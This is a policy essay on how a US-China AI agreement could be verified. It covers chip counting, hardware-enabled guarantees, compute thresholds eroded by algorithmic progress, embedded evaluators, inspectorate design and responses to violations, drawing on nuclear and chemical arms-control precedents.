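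A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a second processor, attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that could confirm claims about how the chip is used or stop it from breaking agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains how these processors could count the operations in a training run across many chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. For controls built into new chips, Ansari reports a longer estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely.

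Other devices would monitor the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to their existing data centres.

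The main methods were at very different stages by late 2026:

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Number and location of declared chips | Exists |
| Facility power and satellite images | Size and rough activity of large sites | Exists |
| Chip register | Where each chip should be | Proposed, needs no new research |
| Location from signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Proposed, with better security needed |
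| Power sensors on chips | Probable type of work | Prototypes on single chips |
| Built-in counters | Probable type of work | Counters exist, detectors are prototypes |
| Training records and repeated computation | Whether a declared run took place | Research, with a prototype for inference |
| Network devices | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Proposed |
| FlexHEG processors | Operations used and rules followed | Proposed |

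Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they think physical access can often substitute for technology. Both views are right, but this substitution makes the political problem harder, since a state that cannot offer a sealed counter has to admit more foreign inspectors.

People are another source of evidence, since a large AI project employs many who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, and expect governments to use their own intelligence agencies. None of these methods depends on new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

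### Why would no fixed quantity of compute last?

It is tempting to look for an AI equivalent of the significant quantity, a number of operations below which a training run is harmless. Whatever the right figure for plutonium is, it does not shrink much from one year to the next. But the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls quickly as developers find better algorithms and data. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a task that takes 10^26 operations today will take

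10^26 ÷ r^t

after t years. The next table shows the result after three years, with the number of chips that could do the work in 90 days at the assumed speed. The last column applies the sampling rule to a stock of 100,000.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed for 90 days | Checks to detect the loss of that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | fewer than 10 |
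| 3 times | 4 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 250 |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^23 | 150 | 2,000 |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 32 | 8,900 |

So after three years, the same inspectors might have to do hundreds of times more work to check the same stock for the same danger, and faster chips would make the job even harder.

The figure of 3 comes mainly from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of about 1.8 to 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3, using the falling price of using AI models after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)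 gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this kind of estimate.

The figure of 6 is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines scores from 38 tests into one scale of ability. Only three families of models had enough data to estimate how much ability increases with compute, and the paper's results ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

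Other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published values from 1.1 to 300 times per year and gives a personal best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. If a factor of 60 per year lasted for three years, a single chip could match today's 10^26-operation training run in about two weeks. This is more a reason to doubt that such a rate can last than a reason for treaty negotiators to plan for it.

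A single yearly rate may also misdescribe this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Most of the measured gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If larger runs do benefit more, a treaty that held compute down might also slow the improvement in algorithms, and the limit would last longer than the table suggests. But the experiments used small models, and the conclusion about large ones requires extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI adds that much of the measured progress may come from better training data, which a limit on compute might not slow.

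Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A fixed limit therefore becomes outdated, because more and more ordinary models exceed it and models that would once have needed more compute to become dangerous fall below it. The European law lets officials change its threshold but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for doing so. A treaty could require regular revision or base its limit on what models can do. A limit based on capabilities would depend on tests, which MIRI considered unable to keep up with the models as of 2026.

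### Which methods protect weights and trade secrets?

Model weights are worth stealing because a rival with enough chips can use them immediately. Most developers and governments would therefore reject a verification method that reveals them, which is consistent with the transparency–security trade-off.

Counting chips reveals the location and size of a data centre but nothing about the weights, and power readings usually reveal little about them either. A coarse sensor, like the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory, measures one feature and leaves the rest hidden. A more precise sensor can reveal too much. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of an AI model from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Negotiators would have to agree on how precisely a sensor may measure, as well as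 on where to put it.

Repeating part of a training run is riskier because it requires the actual weights and data. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and that would release only the result. Both sides would have to trust the centre's chips, software and building. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve and list such a centre among the projects that governments would need to start early.

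Chips can also protect data from the people who operate them. In confidential computing, which some AI chips already support, data stays encrypted outside a protected area, and the chip issues a signed statement of which software is running. The user has to trust the manufacturer, and the method offers limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip. According to the report on the May workshop, current versions are unsuitable for training or running the largest models.

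Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust because they prove mathematically that a computation was correct, and they reveal nothing else about it. Producing one has usually taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation. Researchers at the workshop reported that this gap was closing for inference, and that real-time proofs for leading models were becoming plausible in the coming years.

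Practical demonstrations have gone furthest with safety tests. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic could inspect each other's code. The article argues that code can protect secrets better than human inspectors, because people remember what they see, while programmers can write code that keeps and sends only what a check requires. Code can do this, but both sides must also know that the machine is running the code they inspected. The organisations in the trial also wanted to cooperate, whereas a treaty between rivals would need methods that work even when one side tries to defeat them.

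## Which safeguards disputes would an AI agreement repeat?

The AI arrangements that the United States and China announced in the autumn of 2026 contain no published provision for either country to check what the other does. Negotiators who wanted inspections would have to start almost from scratch, but this would at least give them a chance to settle some questions that the IAEA's members argued about for decades.

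In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", the name President Trump prefers. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times.

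Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He described no way to check this, and one would be hard to design. A log might show that an officer approved an order, but not whether the officer understood it or simply accepted the software's recommendation.

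The two leaders disagreed more about wider rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips. China opposed the restriction, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

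### Auditors inside the companies

American companies have accepted some outside checks, though only voluntarily. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and give the results to a board committee. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

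Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The Soviet Union asked much the same question about Euratom.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) goes further. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants every leading developer to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this at once, and had begun working with evaluators by November, according to Amodei's *We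 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). That paper also proposes a law requiring audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that develops its own successors.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. His objection is more about who sets the pace than about whether evaluators could measure it. But it also exposes a weakness in any voluntary scheme, because a company can send away evaluators it invited.

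Amodei's plan is much less specific about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to coordinate with Beijing, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously, and also to keep advanced chips out of China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei models the speed limit on the SALT missile agreements. The article correctly objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Evaluators inside a company could estimate how much of its research is done by AI systems, but China and the United States would each have to admit the other's evaluators, or neutral ones, to its most valuable laboratories.

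### Who would send the inspectors?

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines who did the inspecting under past treaties, covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The study came out of the same two-day event at Uppsala as the two database studies described earlier.

| | Two-party treaties | Treaties with more parties |
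|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms using an organisation's inspectors | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses against interfering with national technical means | 10 | 0 |
| Clauses against concealment | 7 | 0 |

In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in about 95 per cent of cases. One reason is that mutual inspection involves far more relationships as membership grows. If every member may inspect every other, n members have n(n − 1) inspecting relationships. That is 2 for two countries, 90 for ten, and 37,056 for the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Organisations relied on remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

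These figures show which mechanisms negotiators chose, but don't measure how well they worked. They also count mechanisms instead of treaties, so a few long agreements between Washington and Moscow probably account for much of the first column. More than half of the mechanisms in larger treaties did not use an organisation's inspectors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on this record to propose a new organisation for a worldwide AI treaty. Its first layer would be continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing use, along with data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or a member asked, and would make routine visits to the largest sites. The monitoring is modelled on the test-ban treaty's network of 337 facilities. That network detects explosions, which natural events seldom closely resemble, whereas an unusual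 rise in a data centre's power use may only mean that it has more customers.

An organisation of this kind has several advantages over mutual inspection. Its findings are harder to dismiss as a rival's accusation, and it can tell members whether a state is complying without passing on everything its inspectors saw. It can also offer members benefits in return. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy, and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, supports peaceful chemistry. An AI body could similarly share safe applications.

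They compared five existing arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who decides | A serious dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Its own inspectors | A 35-member Board | Iran |
| START treaties | The other party | Both governments, by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended New START in 2023 |
| OPCW | Its own inspectors | A 41-member council, usually by two-thirds | Syria lost some of its rights in 2021, with little effect by 2024 |
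| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | Nobody, though members exchange information | All members, by consensus | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody, though members file yearly reports | Members, through consultation | A secret Soviet programme employed over 50,000 people |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and their best evidence is the Soviet biological programme, which ran from 1973 to 1991. Western governments learned its scale only from two defectors. But a comparison of five well-known cases can't show that inspectors would have found it, since Iraq hid a large programme while inspectors were visiting. The comparison is more useful for understanding how decisions get stuck. Bodies that need consensus can't adapt when one member objects. Two-party treaties avoid that problem but may collapse when relations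 between the parties break down.

The main argument against copying the IAEA is that its obligatory safeguards exempt the strongest powers. An AI agreement would achieve little unless it covered the United States and China. The precedents for inspections between two rivals of that size are the INF and START treaties, which had no international inspectorate. An organisation like the IAEA would also take time to build. The IAEA was forty years old when its members approved the Additional Protocol.

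A two-party agreement would therefore probably be quicker, but it would not cover data centres in third countries. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres outside China, which is one reason for the American chip rules of November. Neither government could send inspectors to a third country without that country's consent. The two could begin by inspecting each other and later invite countries that host large data centres to join. In that case, they should decide at the start whether an organisation would eventually take over the inspections, because the Euratom countries showed how hard it is to replace inspectors whom governments already trust.

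### How much certainty is enough?

Negotiators could write the required level of certainty into the treaty, leave it to a technical committee, or say nothing and rely on judgement. Figures in the text give both sides the same standard, but they go out of date. A committee can revise them, though its members may disagree. Relying on judgement makes the treaty easiest to sign but postpones the whole dispute, as INFCIRC/153 did by not defining "timely detection".

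A time limit for AI would have to be short. Take a limit of 10^26 operations and the chip speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A state that secretly used 100,000 chips would break the limit in

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A one-month goal for detecting violations would already be too slow. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten days after one year and about three days after two. A state with only 10,000 chips would take ten times as long. The goal therefore has to depend on how many chips a state could divert, and somebody has to keep updating it as algorithms improve.

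The Wassenaar Arrangement shows the danger of requiring consensus for each update. An agreement could instead lower the limit by a fixed percentage every year unless members vote to change it, so that deadlock would tighten the rules instead of loosening them. But estimates of progress vary so widely that any percentage would be partly a guess, and a government that expected to fall behind might refuse to sign.

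An AI agreement should also specify what happens when inspectors miss a goal. The IAEA and its critics argued for decades about plants where inspectors could not meet the agency's goals. The agreement could require extra access at any site where monitoring falls short, which would give operators a reason to make their sites easier to check.

### May inspectors go beyond declared sites?

This dispute is the easiest to settle in writing. The treaty can state that a declaration must be complete as well as correct, that inspectors may test both, and that they may use information from any source. With those terms, the IAEA would have avoided the arguments over its authority in 1981 and 2012. Governments that fear forged intelligence could ask for a rule that lets a tip justify a visit but never a finding of violation.

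The harder choice is who can start an inspection of an undeclared place.

| Who starts it | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Another member | A state with good intelligence can act at once | Governments may not want to accuse a powerful country |
| The inspectorate | It can follow up its own evidence | Members may suspect bias, or withhold support |
| An automatic trigger | Nobody has to make an accusation | False alarms, and cheats who learn to stay below the trigger |

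The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the first method in its challenge inspections, which its members left unused for decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that formal challenges usually go unused when a great power backs the violator, so they favour automatic triggers.

A trigger would need careful setting. Suppose that a network watches 500 data centres and tests each one's readings every week, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. It would produce

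500 × 52 × 0.01 = 260 false alarms a year.

No inspectorate could treat five suspected violations a week as serious, and members would soon stop paying attention to the reports. An alarm could lead first to a request for records, and to a visit only if the records did not explain it. Even then, the network can only detect violations that show up in the data it receives. A hidden site with its own generators and unregistered chips might not set off an alarm.

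For such sites, a treaty could protect other sources of information by forbidding members to interfere with each other's satellites or hide data centres from them. In the Uppsala data, only two-party treaties have such clauses, but a larger treaty could adopt them too. The Soviet defectors are also a reason to protect whistleblowers, although a government determined to cheat will not honour that promise.

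### How would an agreement protect secrets?

Negotiators can keep inspectors outside the building, let them in under strict rules, or use devices that report only whether a site complies. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side learned much about how the other built its missiles. Checking what leaves the gate would not work for AI, because a stolen or forbidden model can leave as data. Inspectors would have to monitor the site's network instead.

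Embedded evaluators see almost everything, so they can catch a company that follows its rules only on paper. This may work between an American company and an American evaluator, who share a legal system and can sue each other. Between rival states, an evaluator with employee-like access could easily spy, so the transparency–security trade-off would be severe. Devices reveal less, but the ones a treaty would most need are not ready.

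An AI inspectorate could also struggle to recruit inspectors and to keep them from taking companies' secrets to competitors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most careers to seven years, which drives away experienced people. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would regularly lose staff who knew several companies' secrets, and those companies' competitors would want to hire them. Banning former inspectors from joining the industry for some years would reduce this risk but make recruitment even harder. Higher pay and longer careers would help with both problems and would cost little compared with the data centres.

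Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more intrusion the more dangerous they think AI is. An agreement could allow for this by defining two levels of access and the kind of incident that would move members from the lower to the higher. Governments would then not have to negotiate access during a crisis. But they would have to define the incident narrowly, or a rival could use a minor accident to demand entry.

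### Who declares a violation?

Under the START treaties, a commission of the two governments dealt with disputes in private and by consensus. This suited technical misunderstandings and resolved the disputes that arose under START I, but it could not deal with a government that no longer wanted to take part. The United States complained in January 2023 that the New START commission had not met since October 2021, and Russia suspended the treaty the next month.

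A council of members can reach a decision over the objections of the accused. The outcome then depends on the size of the majority required and, even more, on what happens if the council does nothing. The OPCW's council has 41 members and needs 28 votes for most decisions of substance, so 14 members can block a finding. But a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it. If the rule required 31 votes to approve an inspection, 11 members could prevent one. In an AI agreement, the default could matter more than who gets a seat on the council, though diplomats may concentrate on seats, as they did at the IAEA, where 13 of the 35 places on the Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

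The inspectors themselves could also declare violations, which would be quicker and less open to vote trading. But a finding of violation can lead to sanctions or war, and governments are unlikely to hand that decision to officials who don't answer to voters. A chief inspector with that power would also come under great pressure before using it.

A workable division would let the inspectorate publish a technical finding, such as that it cannot account for a certain number of chips, and give the council a fixed period to decide what the finding means. If the council missed the deadline, the finding would stand. The IAEA already separates the two steps in practice, but the Board has no deadline and took six years in Iran's case. A deadline would stop governments from postponing a decision indefinitely, though it would not make them agree, and it would give the accused state a date by which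 the uncertainty ends.

### What would follow from a violation?

Referral to the UN Security Council, the final step for both the IAEA and the OPCW, would be useless against the United States and China because both have a veto. It might work better against smaller countries, unless a permanent member protected them, as Russia protected Syria.

Wasil and colleagues list the alternatives as action by the AI body or by individual members. The body could suspend a violator's vote and its share of the benefits, but that only matters if the benefits are valuable. The obvious benefit would be access to chips. However, the United States already restricts China's access, and Bessent complained of "a paucity of orders" from China even for the H200, the best chip it may buy. A country building its own chip industry will be hard to threaten with the loss of foreign chips.

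Individual members can respond faster. In the simplest arrangement, a proven violation would release the other party from the same limit. The threat is credible because the injured party would want to carry it out anyway. But carrying it out ends the agreement, which is far too strong a response to a late report or a broken seal. A graduated list of responses could begin with more inspections, then suspend benefits, and allow withdrawal only after a large violation. However, a government that knows the penalty for each violation may decide that a small one is worth it.

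Consequences also need to apply to states that accuse others of violations. Iran's case suggests that a state will hide sites if it thinks inspectors' reports may guide an air strike. Members of an AI agreement could promise never to attack a declared data centre, even after a finding of violation, and accept penalties for breaking that promise. The promise would be hard to enforce against a great power, but it would still offer more protection than the NPT does.

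### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Private companies own most advanced AI, but private operators also run many nuclear and chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass laws and set up a national authority so that inspectors can get in. This weakens the objection that governments would be signing an AI agreement on behalf of firms they don't control. Deciding who reports what is harder for AI, because AI companies operate across borders. If a company from one country rents chips in a second and trains a model for a customer in a third, the treaty has to say which government must declare the work. With nuclear material, the state where it is located reports it.

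Civilian and military uses of AI are also harder to separate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train medical models or cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. Uranium is a closer comparison than sarin because it also has both civilian and military uses, and the IAEA handles this by counting it. Counting chips would likewise help verify a limit on computing power, but not a ban on particular uses. Exempting military data centres would open a larger gap than the submarine clause did, because a government could move ordinary training into them.

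The speed of change in AI is the most serious of these difficulties. The rules that chemical inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI's cycle of change is six to 24 months, and the committee that wrote INFCIRC/153 needed nine months just for a model agreement. Flexible annexes would help when limits only need new numbers, but not if developers found a way to build dangerous systems without large data centres, since most of the proposed inspections depend on those. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI could also speed up inspectors' work.

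Some agreements may need hardly any inspection. Each government gains from a channel for reporting incidents as long as the other sometimes uses it, and testing methods are useful to whoever receives them. Both governments also have their own reasons not to let software start a war. Like the 1963 test ban, an AI agreement might also cover only what can be seen from a distance, such as the size of data centres, and exclude algorithms.

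How much this approach can achieve depends on what each side wants. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of an AI race between two countries. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one case, both countries pause of their own accord and need no inspectors. In another, both race whatever they know about each other. In a third, both would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so verification determines whether they do. In the fourth, where the article places Amodei's essay, the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it. In the model, the country behind then stops only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. Inspectors could tell the leader that its rival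 was still racing, but they could not give the rival a reason to stop.
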